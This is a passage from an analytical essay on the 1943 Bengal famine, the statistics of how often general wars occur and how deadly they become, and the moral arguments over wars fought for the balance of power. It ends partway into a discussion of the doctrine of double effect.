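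Calcutta produced more than half of India's war goods, and in August 1942 the government told the city's employers that feeding the industrial area was a very high priority. By December a scheme run by the Bengal Chamber of Commerce was supplying food to about a million workers and dependants. Employers sold it to them at the controlled prices of August and paid the difference themselves. The scheme protected the workers, but it also set rich firms bidding against villagers for the same rice.

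Other provinces made matters worse by forbidding exports. In June 1943 rice cost more than 30 rupees in one Bengal market and just over 6 in Sind, on the other side of India. Under Delhi's plan, other provinces were to send Bengal 370,000 tons over a year, but Bengal received 44,000 in the first seven months.

### Was there enough rice in Bengal?

Amartya Sen, an economist who had seen the famine as a boy, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that Bengal had enough food for everybody in 1943. He estimated that supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He attributed the deaths to a collapse in what he called entitlements, the food that people can lawfully get with what they own or earn. War spending raised incomes in Calcutta, while farm labourers' wages lagged behind the price of rice. Speculators then bought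 rice, hoping to resell it for more, and turned a small shortfall into a disastrous one.

The authorities had also blamed hoarding, and in the summer of 1943 they searched for hoards. In June some 30,000 temporary workers helped local committees search the countryside. In August 2,850 officials visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found enough to feed the city for about a month. According to a confidential memorandum from Delhi, the rural districts held just over 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus.

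Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage. He points out that officials prosecuted 622 cases of hoarding and profiteering in July, but only 43 involved rice, so they were able to catch hoarders when there were hoards to find. If merchants had been holding back large stocks, releasing them after the good harvest of December 1943 should also have driven the price well below its earlier level. But early in 1944 the inflation-adjusted price of rice was about the same as two years before.

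The Commission had taken a position between these two. It thought the supply for 1943 fell short by about three weeks' consumption, but that the government could have prevented the famine by controlling prices and sharing out the available rice. Ó Gráda's evidence against large hoards is strong. Yet Sen's account of who starved holds even if he overestimated the supply, because a three-week shortage does not explain why some people ate normally and others had nothing. The size of the shortage matters more for judging the government in London. If Bengal had enough rice, its own officials could have saved the victims by redistributing it, but if it did not, many victims depended on grain from outside.

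### The ships

In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's chief minister to send more rice to Ceylon even if Bengal went short. By mid-July Linlithgow was urgently asking London for food imports. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, had for months blamed hoarding for the shortage, but he put the request to the War Cabinet on 31 July. He argued that without food India would be much less useful as a base for the war.

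The War Cabinet replied that India's problem was hoarding. It offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would be shipped to Ceylon and held there until instructions came. General Auchinleck, who commanded the army in India, told his superiors in London that food imports were at least as important as munitions. On 24 September the War Cabinet nevertheless decided that it could not divert ships to bring grain to India before the next harvest.

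Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks", at least as far as the war was concerned. But he thought Churchill made too little allowance for Britain's responsibility to its empire. By then, Britain was letting ships take food to Greece, which was under enemy occupation.

The offer of 150,000 tons was small compared with India's needs, but it would have given the 6 million worst-affected people in Bengal a pound of grain a day for eight weeks. Bengal was short by roughly 540,000 tons, if the Commission's estimate of the shortage is right and the province needed about 9.3 million tons a year, as one of its ministers had claimed.

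### The toll and the blame

Health officials recorded 688,846 more deaths in 1943 than in an average year, and another 422,371 above the average in the first half of 1944. The Commission knew that the officials had missed many deaths. Some of the village watchmen who reported deaths had left for better-paid work at military bases or had died, and nobody recorded most of the people who died by the roadside. The Commission therefore raised the figure for 1943 to about a million and settled on a total of about 1.5 million.

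It refused to go higher because the number of recorded deaths fell in January, after officials had improved the recording at the end of 1943. If they had been missing half of all deaths, better recording should have raised the number. It also rejected an estimate of 3.5 million by K. P. Chattopadhyaya, an anthropologist in Calcutta. He had found that a tenth of the people in sample groups from the worst areas had died, and assumed that two-thirds of the province had suffered as badly.

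Later estimates are mostly higher than the Commission's. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated about 2.1 million deaths. *The Bengal Famine*, a critique of Sen's analysis, gives perhaps 1.5 million deaths from hunger and as many from epidemics. The historian Benjamin Siegel gives 3.5 million. A total of 2 to 3 million seems likely, since the Commission's figures stop at June 1944 and malaria, smallpox and cholera kept killing weakened people after that.

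The Commission mainly blamed the Government of Bengal, which had failed to control the supply of rice, abandoned price controls in March 1943 and insisted that there was no shortage. It criticised Delhi for approving the end of controls and for taking too long to organise supplies from other provinces. It also blamed Bengalis who had made fortunes from the famine. Its concluding chapter has a section on each of the three, but none on the War Cabinet. In January 1944, however, the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* had placed part of the blame on Amery's own office.

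Madhusree Mukerjee, who wrote a book on Churchill and the famine, argues that he could have sent food but refused, partly out of contempt for Indians. His defenders reply that Britain was short of ships, that Japan had caused the crisis by taking Burma, and that Indian politicians ran Bengal. The shortage was real. Britain's transport minister told Amery in September that he did not have enough ships for operations the cabinet had already approved. In April 1944 Churchill asked President Roosevelt for American ships to carry Australian wheat to India, and Roosevelt declined.

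The War Cabinet's neglect caused some of the deaths in Bengal, though the Cabinet did not seek them. Nearly all the deaths came after June 1943, so grain shipped from Australia in August could still have saved many people. The Cabinet was saving the ships for operations it had chosen itself, and it still believed that grain was being hoarded after two searches had found very little. London did not cause the price rise early that year, but its decisions do not excuse the mistakes made in Calcutta and Delhi.

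The government fed the workers of Calcutta because it needed their output, but it could continue the war without farm labourers. That is probably why Amery and Auchinleck, who wanted food for everyone, argued that hunger would harm the army. Amery's diary suggests that he cared more than his colleagues did, but he couldn't change their decision.

The authorities also had little to fear from the starving. Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press and the threat of losing elections force governments to act. Bengal had newspapers and an elected assembly, but its villagers could not vote out the War Cabinet. Ó Gráda suggests that Sen's argument may not hold even for democracies when they are at war. The government had closed or censored papers that supported the independence movement, and *The Statesman* repeated the official line until July. In August *The Statesman*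 published photographs of people dying in the streets of Calcutta, and newspapers abroad picked them up. Lord Wavell, the new viceroy, visited in October and brought in the army to distribute food. Siegel describes how the pictures and reports persuaded Indians in other provinces that the deaths had been preventable, and strengthened their demand for self-rule.

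## How often do such wars come, and how bad can they get?

Between 1618 and 1939 a general war began about once every forty years, but the gaps varied widely. Only four years separated the War of the League of Augsburg from the War of the Spanish Succession, while 99 years passed between Waterloo and 1914. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a general war. Scholars disagree about whether this long peace marks a lasting change, partly because wars differ so much in size that a long quiet period proves little.

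### The general wars side by side

The table combines estimates for individual wars with Levy's counts of battle deaths among great-power soldiers, which Goldstein reprints. It gives only battle deaths for the five wars between 1672 and 1763. It omits the Dutch war against Philip II because Levy's counts cover only England's part in it.

| War | Years | Great powers' battle deaths | All deaths | Share of population | Civilian share of deaths |
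|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 2.1 million | 2–6 million (population loss) | 15–40% of the German lands | 60–90% |
| Dutch War | 1672–1678 | 342,000 | – | 0.4% of Europe (battle only) | – |
| League of Augsburg | 1688–1697 | 680,000 | – | 0.7% of Europe (battle only) | – |
| Spanish Succession | 1701–1713 | 1.3 million | – | 1.2% of Europe (battle only) | – |
| Austrian Succession | 1739–1748 | 359,000 | – | 0.3% of Europe (battle only) | – |
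| Seven Years' War | 1755–1763 | 992,000 | – | 0.9% of Europe (battle only) | – |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | 1792–1815 | 2.5 million | 3–7 million | 2–4% of Europe | 18–55% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 7.7 million | 15–22 million | about 1% of the world | 35–59% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 12.9 million | 60–75 million | about 3% of the world | 58–72% |

The civilian shares are rough calculations. For the last three wars, the low figure combines the smallest estimate of civilian deaths with the largest estimate of military deaths, and the high figure does the reverse. For the Thirty Years' War, the range is based on a German loss of 5 million people, of whom either 600,000 (from Urlanis's estimates) or 2 million (from Levy's) were soldiers. Some of those 5 million had moved away rather than died, so the true share may be lower.

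Levy also calculated battle deaths per million Europeans, but his rates for the world wars are too high because they imply a European population of about 135 million, when it was more than 400 million. His eighteenth-century rates are probably a little too high for the same reason.

The 119 wars on Levy's list, which runs from 1495 to 1975, killed about 33 million great-power soldiers in battle. The two world wars account for 62 per cent of these deaths, and the nine wars in the table for 87 per cent.

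Wars between great powers also became rarer and deadlier. Goldstein finds only three years without one between 1511 and 1606, but most years after 1815 had none. These wars killed about 13,000 soldiers a year in the 1520s, 156,000 a year in the Napoleonic Wars and about 2 million a year in each world war. He also sees these wars peak roughly every fifty years, in step with long swings in the economy. But his cycles vary from 28 to 65 years, and the Second World War came too early to fit, so they don't help much in predicting the next war.

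### The claim that nine in ten victims are civilians

According to a common claim, civilians made up 10 per cent or less of war deaths around 1900 and 90 per cent by the 1990s. The United Nations Development Programme published a version of this claim in 1998, and the European Union repeated the 90 per cent figure in its 2003 security strategy.

Roberts (2010), in *Lives and Statistics*, traces the figure partly to a 1991 Uppsala University report on 36 armed conflicts. Nine in ten of the report's "victims" were civilians, but those victims included people who had fled their homes. Among the dead alone, the report's figures give a civilian share of just over 60 per cent, and that assumes civilians were half of the dead in the 23 conflicts with no breakdown of deaths. The other likely origin is an annual compilation by Ruth Leger Sivard. Roberts considers its figures, which include deaths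 from famine, guesswork.

Better studies of single wars give very different results. Demographers at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia estimated that the Bosnian war killed 104,732 people, 40 per cent of them civilians. For Iraq between March 2003 and June 2006, Roberts finds ratios from about three civilians per combatant to more than ten, depending on the source. The highest ratio comes from a survey whose methods other researchers have severely criticised. He thinks it likely that civilians made up nearly nine tenths of the dead in Cambodia in 1975–79 and Rwanda in 1994, where governments organised mass killings. A similar share is possible in some African wars if the count includes deaths from hunger and disease.

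The claim is no better supported for earlier wars. Civilians may have been nearly nine tenths of the dead in the Thirty Years' War. The shares in the table do not rise steadily from one war to the next, because they depend on where armies fought, whether a government set out to kill civilians, and which deaths historians count. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, points out that historians don't know the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. The book he is reviewing, by Alexander Downes, puts noncombatant deaths in all twentieth-century wars at 43 to 54 million, though many historians would give a similar figure for the Second World War alone.

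### Why averages mislead

The median war between states since 1823 has killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million, according to data used in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme wars are common enough to account for most of the deaths.

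In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow such a distribution, with the same average as now. Some 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A person walking among them would pass thousands of tiny people and might conclude that giants did not exist.

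Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, proposed in the mid-twentieth century that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α for some constant α. Clauset estimates α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that a war exceeds x deaths is then proportional to x^−0.53, so wars with more than 100,000 deaths are only about 3.4 times as rare as wars with more than 10,000. When α is below 2, the average size of a war never settles as more wars are counted, because eventually one is large enough to push it up again.

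A war cannot kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) builds this limit into its analysis of 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians. Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population, then 7.2 billion, lies at infinity. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched data, then convert it back to obtain a finite average death toll.

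To compare wars across centuries, they also scale each death toll up to the world population of 2015. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on this scale, the average in the historical record is 17.7 million deaths. The average from their curve is 36.9 million, because the curve allows for wars larger than any that have happened. Many of the tolls are uncertain (estimates for one rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million), but the shape of the curve hardly changes when they vary the figures or remove some of the wars.

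### Is the peace since 1945 a trend?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined, and that great powers and rich countries have almost stopped fighting one another since 1945, a period others call the long peace. Cirillo and Taleb reply that this period has been too short to establish a trend. Wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Cirillo and Taleb say their results contradict claims of a decline, but also concede that the data support neither a change nor the absence of one.

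*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the period is unusual. It used the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003.

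Clauset then simulated thousands of alternative histories. He kept the date of each war but drew its size at random from the whole record, so later wars were no more likely to be small than earlier ones. Of these histories, 62 per cent contained a period at least as quiet as the one after 1940, and 11 per cent contained one at least as violent as 1914–1939. The times between wars also fit a constant yearly chance of a new war. The quiet after 1945 would have to last about another century (100 to 140 years, by the estimate he gave Nautilus) before this method could distinguish it from luck.

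The same model gives the odds of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. On average, a new war between states began every 1.91 years, and 51 of the 95 had at least 7,061 battle deaths. On the fitted curve, about 1.6 per cent of wars above that size would match the Second World War, which would mean one roughly every 220 years, or a 37 per cent chance in any century. Clauset repeats the calculation with many resampled versions of the record, some of which make very large wars more likely, and gets one every 161 years, or a 43 per cent chance. Both estimates assume that the odds have stayed the same since 1823.

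Clauset acknowledges that his result only makes a dramatic change unlikely and does not prove that nothing changed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports a related objection from Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat, who say that nobody should conclude that nothing changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War.

Much of the disagreement is about which wars to count. Spagat notes that "long peace" originally meant the absence of war between great powers, while Cirillo and Taleb use it for a decline of war in general. Levy's list has 63 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945, or about one every seven years. At that rate, there would have been about nine in the 65 years after 1945, but there was only one, the Korean War. The chance of one or none would be about one in a thousand, the figure Pinker gives in his book. But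 the rate had fallen long before 1945, with only eight of these wars beginning between 1815 and 1945. At that lower rate, the chance of one or none would be about 9 per cent in 65 years, and about 4 per cent in the 81 years to 2026. This is fairly good evidence that great powers have become less likely to fight each other, though much weaker than Pinker's figure suggests.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker also cites evidence that does not come from counting wars: conquest has nearly disappeared, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy have fallen, and rich countries no longer plan wars against one another. Scholars noticed many of these changes decades ago, so he did not pick them out only after a long run of peace. Clauset's model leaves out all such information.

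Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, made the most detailed case against a decline in war in *Only the Dead* (2019). He separately examined how often states start conflicts and how deadly wars become. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from his research group, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s.

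Pinker objected in National Geographic that Braumoeller's count of conflicts mixes minor clashes with major wars. For example, the US missile strike on Sudan in 1998 carried much less risk of escalation than the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The objection does not apply to Braumoeller's separate finding about lethality.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted that wars between states did not become rarer during the Cold War. He and his colleagues found several such wars after 1945 that the Correlates of War list had missed, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961. But he was more hopeful about the future, because the world had gone seventeen years with hardly any war between states. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that run.

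Other researchers have tried to find out whether war sizes changed, and when. Van Weezel notes in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) that earlier studies proposed 1950 and 1965, among other dates. He finds no decline in the number of deaths per war, but some evidence of a lower risk of dying in battle from 1947 onwards. Both can be true because the world's population has grown, so the same number of deaths means a lower risk for the average person. In *Testing Clausewitz*, Cederman, Warren and Sornette link an earlier shift towards larger wars to the mass nationalism that followed the French Revolution.

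### How a war becomes large

In a talk at the Modern War Institute, Braumoeller said that wars have far more potential to escalate than most people realise, and that nobody knows why. In 2025, Clauset and colleagues studied escalation in civil and interstate wars between 1946 and 2008 by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. If a war kills 1,000 soldiers in its first year and deaths grow tenfold in each of the next two years, it kills 100,000 in its third.

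Researchers found that a war's intensity was about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. A war's duration was a poor guide to its size, and simulations without escalation produced too few large wars. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states showed no such limit. That contrast is uncertain, because only 18 of the interstate wars lasted long enough to measure a change from one year to the next. If the findings are right, a government that starts a war with another state can't rely on the first year to show how many people the war will eventually kill.

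### What nuclear weapons changed

A state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first attack can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war. In the bargaining model, this greatly increases a and b, the losses each side would suffer from fighting, and so widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If each side would lose five times the value of the prize by fighting, even giving up the whole prize is better than war. Great powers therefore have a strong reason to avoid a general war, and they have not fought one since 1945.

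Deterrence may not deserve all the credit, however. Reiter emphasises democracy, trade and international organisations, and says American mediation helped limit two crises between India and Pakistan, in 1999 and 2002, when both had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also make the worst possible war much worse. Goldstein suggested that great-power wars after 1945 might be fewer and shorter but even deadlier, and Pinker accepts that war can become less likely while the worst case becomes more destructive.

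Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war could come from hunger in countries that took no part. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, ruining harvests around the world. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. India and Pakistan together had about 1.65 billion inhabitants, so even if all of them died, at least 350 million of the dead would be from other countries. The same calculation for the war between the United States and Russia gives more than 4.5 billion deaths in other countries.

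These estimates depend on how much smoke would rise that high, which other scientists dispute, and on how much countries would share food and adapt their farming. But 5 billion deaths would be more than 60 per cent of the world's population, while no conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19 per cent.

A small yearly chance of a war that kills billions could outweigh the benefit of fewer great-power wars. A war that kills 70 million people once every 161 years causes about 435,000 deaths a year on average. A war that kills 5 billion people, with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, would cause an average of 500,000. Nobody knows the real chance, and Pinker agrees with Taleb that no single figure can sum up the expected harm from future wars.

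## Were these deaths the price of the balance, and was the price justified?

After most of the general wars since 1618, Europe still had several great powers, and large numbers of bystanders were dead. Critics of the balance of power have long connected these two facts in an argument like this:

- General wars kept any one state from dominating the others.
- Those wars killed bystanders in vast numbers.
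- The balance therefore preserved the great powers at the bystanders' expense.

Historians agree that the wars killed vast numbers of bystanders, but they dispute whether governments fought for the sake of the balance and whether fighting restored it. The conclusion also depends on how bystanders would have fared if the threatened powers had given way, which the argument leaves out.

### Who was balancing, and who wanted to dominate?

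Defenders of the balance blame the would-be hegemon for the deaths. In their view, Hitler and Napoleon caused the wars, and the coalitions only responded. This fits 1939 well but 1803 less well. Britain and France had made peace at Amiens the year before, and Britain had promised to leave Malta. Napoleon tightened his hold on Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands, while Britain stayed in Malta and declared war in May 1803.

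It is hard to find anyone in the eighteenth century who wanted only a balance. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argues that governments filled their treaties with talk of equilibrium while each sought primacy. In 1756 the Austrian chancellor, Kaunitz, wanted to destroy Prussia as well as recover Silesia from it. Britain tried to eliminate France's position in North America and the Caribbean, and France supported uprisings in Scotland. Sofka calls the diplomats of the period "frustrated Napoleons". A shortage of money frustrated them, because armies and navies were expensive and tax systems protected the nobility and clergy. Only Britain, in the Seven Years' War, raised enough to achieve its aims, and the war left it with enormous debts.

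If Sofka is right, any balance in this period was accidental, and no government could justify the deaths in the Seven Years' War by pointing to it. But he sets a demanding standard by expecting a balancing state to accept the existing order and limit its own ambitions. Even a greedy state can join a coalition because it fears that another state will dominate, as Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon.

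The First World War is the most disputed case. Fritz Fischer came to see it as a preventive war that Germany chose. In December 1912 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was inevitable, and the sooner the better. German leaders expected Russia to finish a large armament programme by about 1917. In July 1914 they promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might fight. Other historians spread the responsibility more widely. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), for example, gives Russian, French and Serbian decisions much more weight.

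*The elusive explanation* (1989) reprints the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's list of causes, which has items that support each account. It includes German and Austrian expansionism, which suggests a bid for dominance. But it includes tight alliances, inflexible war plans, Britain's failure to deter Germany, and the belief in Berlin and Vienna that their countries would soon be vulnerable. Van Evera thought an exaggerated faith in attack had made all of these more dangerous.

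Jack Snyder tried to explain how expansion and fear worked together. Some German strategists thought that building arms and provoking crises could win concessions without a war. But each crisis tightened the alliances and convinced more people that war was coming. Snyder held that such a spiral requires at least one state arming for conquest or intimidation, so having several rival powers could not by itself explain the war. *The elusive explanation* goes further and treats the years without war as pauses in a conflict that the expansionist states had chosen.

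Snyder's argument seems right about how the war began. The rivalry between alliances better explains why it grew so large, because each great power feared that staying out would leave its own side fatally weaker. But the two sides are hard to tell apart by motive. If Germany attacked because Russia was growing stronger, it could also claim to be protecting the balance of power, and many Germans believed it was.

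### Did the fighting restore a balance?

In *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, Schroeder argues that Europe's five great powers did not balance one another after 1815. Britain and Russia were stronger than the other three and much harder to attack, and when they worked together, they settled matters. He describes a "dual hegemony", British in the west and Russian in the east. The other powers could tolerate it because Britain and Russia seldom used their full power and left them some influence.

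In Schroeder's account, governments usually restrained one another by "grouping", which meant calling a conference and putting joint pressure on whichever state was breaking the rules. In 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed without France to defend the Ottoman sultan against the ruler of Egypt. France prepared for war, largely as a bluff, and backed down when the other four stayed united. Austria and Prussia then helped it retreat with its honour intact.

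In 1819 a French archbishop, Dominique de Pradt, had similarly called Britain and Russia "two colossal powers". *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* (2022), which quotes him, reports that most historians in recent years have accepted Schroeder's analysis. Gruner (1992) disagrees, arguing in *Was There a Reformed Balance of Power System or Cooperative Great Power Hegemony?* that the settlement was a reformed balance among states of different sizes, with built-in checks. The German historian Günther Kronenbitter considers it still disputed whether weighing power against power was decisive in the diplomacy at Vienna.

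This disagreement is partly about whether a balance requires rough equality among five powers or only that no single power can dominate all the others. In 1815 the five were not roughly equal, but none could dominate all the others, since neither Britain nor Russia could dominate the other. Schroeder's argument matters more as an explanation of the peace that followed. He thinks governments supported the settlement because they had learned that war and expansion could not make them secure. The long peace then depended on this change of mind, which the coalition's victory over Napoleon did not guarantee. The victors of 1918 beat their enemy just as thoroughly, but the peace that followed lasted only twenty years.

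In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union could each stop the other from dominating the world, so a balance existed again. It did not protect the independence of smaller states. Britain and France had gone to war over Poland, and by the end of the war the Soviet army occupied it. The war freed eastern Europe from German rule, but Moscow soon controlled most of the region's governments, and in 1956 Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary.

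Europe's record also looks unusual beside that of other parts of the world. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little et al., 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), examine whether threatened states usually unite and stop a rising power. Hegemony was a repeated outcome in the book's eight case studies, which range from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD and include Greece and Persia, Rome, ancient India, China, and the Americas before and after Columbus.

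Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why states fail to stop a rising power. Threatened states leave the fighting to others, or join the rising power to share its gains. They may be unsure which neighbour is the greatest danger, and weakening one would-be hegemon can help another. Powerful people inside a state block reforms that would strengthen it, because those reforms threaten them. A clever conqueror makes these problems worse by bribing officials and buying off members of the opposing coalition. If it can also govern what it conquers, each victory gives it more soldiers and taxes for the next war.

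The team counts a system as hegemonic when one state dominates most of it, not necessarily all of it. Even Rome had the Parthian Empire on its border. The finding still refutes the idea that balances always return. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, also finds strong grounds for rejecting balance as the "normal condition" of international relations. Modern Europe may have stayed divided largely because, as Dehio argued, outside powers kept entering the contest.

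A government that goes to war for the balance of power is therefore accepting that people will die for a result it may not get. But the ancient cases don't support the critics either, because people also died in the wars that hegemons won. In 146 BC Rome destroyed Carthage, a city that could no longer threaten it, and by ancient accounts sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery.

### What would giving way have cost?

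For bystanders, the war should be compared with what would have happened if the threatened powers had given way. As an original illustration, suppose domination would kill S bystanders, fighting would kill W more, and fighting has a probability q of preventing domination. If the powers give way, S bystanders die. If they fight, the expected number of deaths is W + (1 − q)S. Fighting therefore leads to fewer expected deaths only when W is less than qS. If domination would kill 10 million and fighting has a 50% chance of preventing it, the war must kill fewer than 5 million. This calculation leaves out liberty and everything else that people value besides staying alive.

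Germany's plan for eastern Europe is the hardest case for critics of the balance of power. In 1941–42 SS officials drew up the General Plan East for German settlement of Poland, the Baltic lands and much of the western Soviet Union. In one version, they estimated that about 45 million people lived in the area and planned to expel some 31 million of them, including at least 80 per cent of Poles, mostly to Siberia. They did not plan food or housing for so many people, and Germany had already decided to starve tens of millions of Soviet citizens to feed its army. A German victory could easily have killed more civilians than the rest of the war did.

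Many of the war's actual victims died under the same policies. Those who fought Germany can't reasonably be blamed for the murder of Poland's Jews or the starvation of prisoners of war. W should include only the deaths that resistance added, and nobody can separate these precisely from the rest. The chance of success also mattered. In the summer of 1940 Britain had no army that could return to the Continent, and its choice to fight on made sense mainly because it hoped for American help.

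The critic can reply that the Soviet Union and Poland were defending themselves against invasion and mass murder, so they needed no theory of the balance to justify fighting. That is true, but Britain was less directly threatened and could probably have made terms with Hitler in 1940. The critic can also reply that nobody could have weighed the plans in 1939, because they date from 1941 and 1942. But Hitler had written in the 1920s that Germany should take land from Russia, and by 1939 he had broken his promise to leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone. Britain had reason to expect something terrible, even if it could not have known the details.

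The comparison for 1914 is much less favourable to the balancers. That September the German chancellor's office drafted war aims that included a weakened France, a Belgium under German control and a customs union across central Europe. In the peace of March 1918, Germany made Russia give up territory that held about a third of its population. German rule could be brutal, and German troops had killed roughly 6,000 Belgian and French civilians in the first months of the war. But nothing in these aims suggests deaths on the scale of the war itself, which killed at least 15 million people. The historian Niall Ferguson has argued that Britain should have stayed out and accepted a Europe under German leadership. His argument depends on how a victorious Germany would have behaved over decades, which nobody knows. The war also did harm later, since Hitler owed much of his early support to Germany's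 defeat.

Any case for peace under one dominant power also has to account for the record of such powers. From 1850 to 1864, China's Qing dynasty fought the Taiping, a movement whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. Common estimates put the deaths at 20 to 30 million, in a population of roughly 430 million. Most of the dead were civilians, and hunger and disease killed more of them than soldiers did. Both armies fought back and forth over the rich farmland of the lower Yangzi and took its grain. Hundreds of thousands of refugees crowded into Shanghai, which British and French troops defended against the Taiping.

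No neighbouring state in East Asia could challenge the Qing, so the mass death of the Taiping war happened inside a dominant empire. The example is imperfect, because Britain had beaten China in 1842 and fought it again, with France, during the rebellion. Still, a dominant power may well prevent wars between states. David Kang, a contributor to the book by Kaufman and colleagues, describes the states of East Asia between 1300 and 1900 as a stable system with China at its head. But the Taiping war is evidence that such dominance doesn't protect the power's own subjects from war.

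### Can fear of a neighbour justify war?

Jurists had argued about wars of balance long before anyone could estimate the deaths they caused. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch exile in Paris, rejected them in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He wrote that a neighbour's growing power might become dangerous, but that the possibility of an attack gives nobody the right to attack first, and that human life never offers complete security. He allowed that a government which already had a just cause could consider its neighbour's strength when deciding whether fighting was wise. Grotius dedicated the book to Louis XIII, who went to war against the Habsburgs ten years later.

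Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, agreed in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that growth alone is no reason for war, but he thought a state's conduct could supply one. If a powerful neighbour had already shown itself to be unjust, greedy or domineering, other states could demand guarantees from it and fight if it refused. He compared this to meeting a stranger in a forest who aims a musket at you. You need not let him fire to find out what he intends. In Vattel's view, the right to act grows with the probability of the danger and the size of the harm. He preferred alliances to war as a means of keeping the balance, and saw Europe as a kind of republic whose members shared an interest in order and liberty.

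The dispute is about whether governments can be trusted to judge their neighbours. Vattel's rule gives the best results when the danger is real and obvious. It would have supported early action against Hitler, who gave plenty of warning, while Grotius's rule might have required waiting for an actual or imminent attack. But governments are most tempted to misuse Vattel's rule when the danger is neither real nor obvious. In the first decade of the Thirty Years' War, nearly every party believed that its enemies were preparing to strike. Each could have found evidence of its neighbour's injustice, and there was no court to correct its judgement.

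Immanuel Kant doubted that a balance of power could bring lasting peace. In a 1793 essay, he compared it to a house in a Jonathan Swift story, built in such perfect equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. He meant that states' power keeps changing, so an arrangement that depends on exact equality will fail at the first disturbance. He wanted states to submit to common laws instead.

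Kant was less hostile to wars of balance than this comparison suggests. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that where no common law exists, a neighbour's menacing growth in power wrongs a weaker state even before the neighbour does anything, and that the weaker state may attack. He derived a right to a balance of power from this. But he also thought states had a duty to leave this lawless condition, and that a ruler may not use his subjects in war as if they were livestock he had raised. They must consent to each war through their representatives. By that standard, both sides were wrong in nearly all the wars on Levy's list before 1914, including the side defending the balance.

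Richard Cobden, an English manufacturer and free-trade campaigner, made a simpler objection. In 1836, when many in Britain wanted to fight Russia to protect the Ottoman Empire, he called the balance of power "an undescribed, indescribable, incomprehensible nothing" (quoted in Kaufman and colleagues). He argued that its supporters could not agree on what it was and that Europe had never adopted it. If any increase in a neighbour's power justified war, he reasoned, an increase through trade and industry would too, and the fighting would never end.

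In an 1858 speech in Birmingham, his ally John Bright called Britain's concern for the balance "a gigantic system of out-door relief for the aristocracy", comparing it to the support that parishes gave the poor. Noble families received the commissions and embassies, and taxpayers paid for the wars. Bright was applying the idea of external cost mainly to the British public. Foreign peasants had even less say, so their complaint would have been stronger.

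Cobden and Bright were most convincing about the wars of their own time, especially the Crimean War, which both opposed. Russia in 1854 was not about to conquer Europe. They had a weaker answer to a state that was, because they relied on trade to make conquest pointless and assumed that rulers would see this.

### Deaths that governments foresaw

Suppose a coalition does have a just cause. It still has to justify the deaths of people who did nothing to deserve them. The usual test is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. An act that will foreseeably kill innocent people may be permissible if three conditions hold:

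- The act is legitimate apart from those deaths.
- The deaths are neither the purpose of the act nor the means by which it achieves its purpose.
- The good it achieves is great enough to outweigh them, which is the requirement of proportionality.

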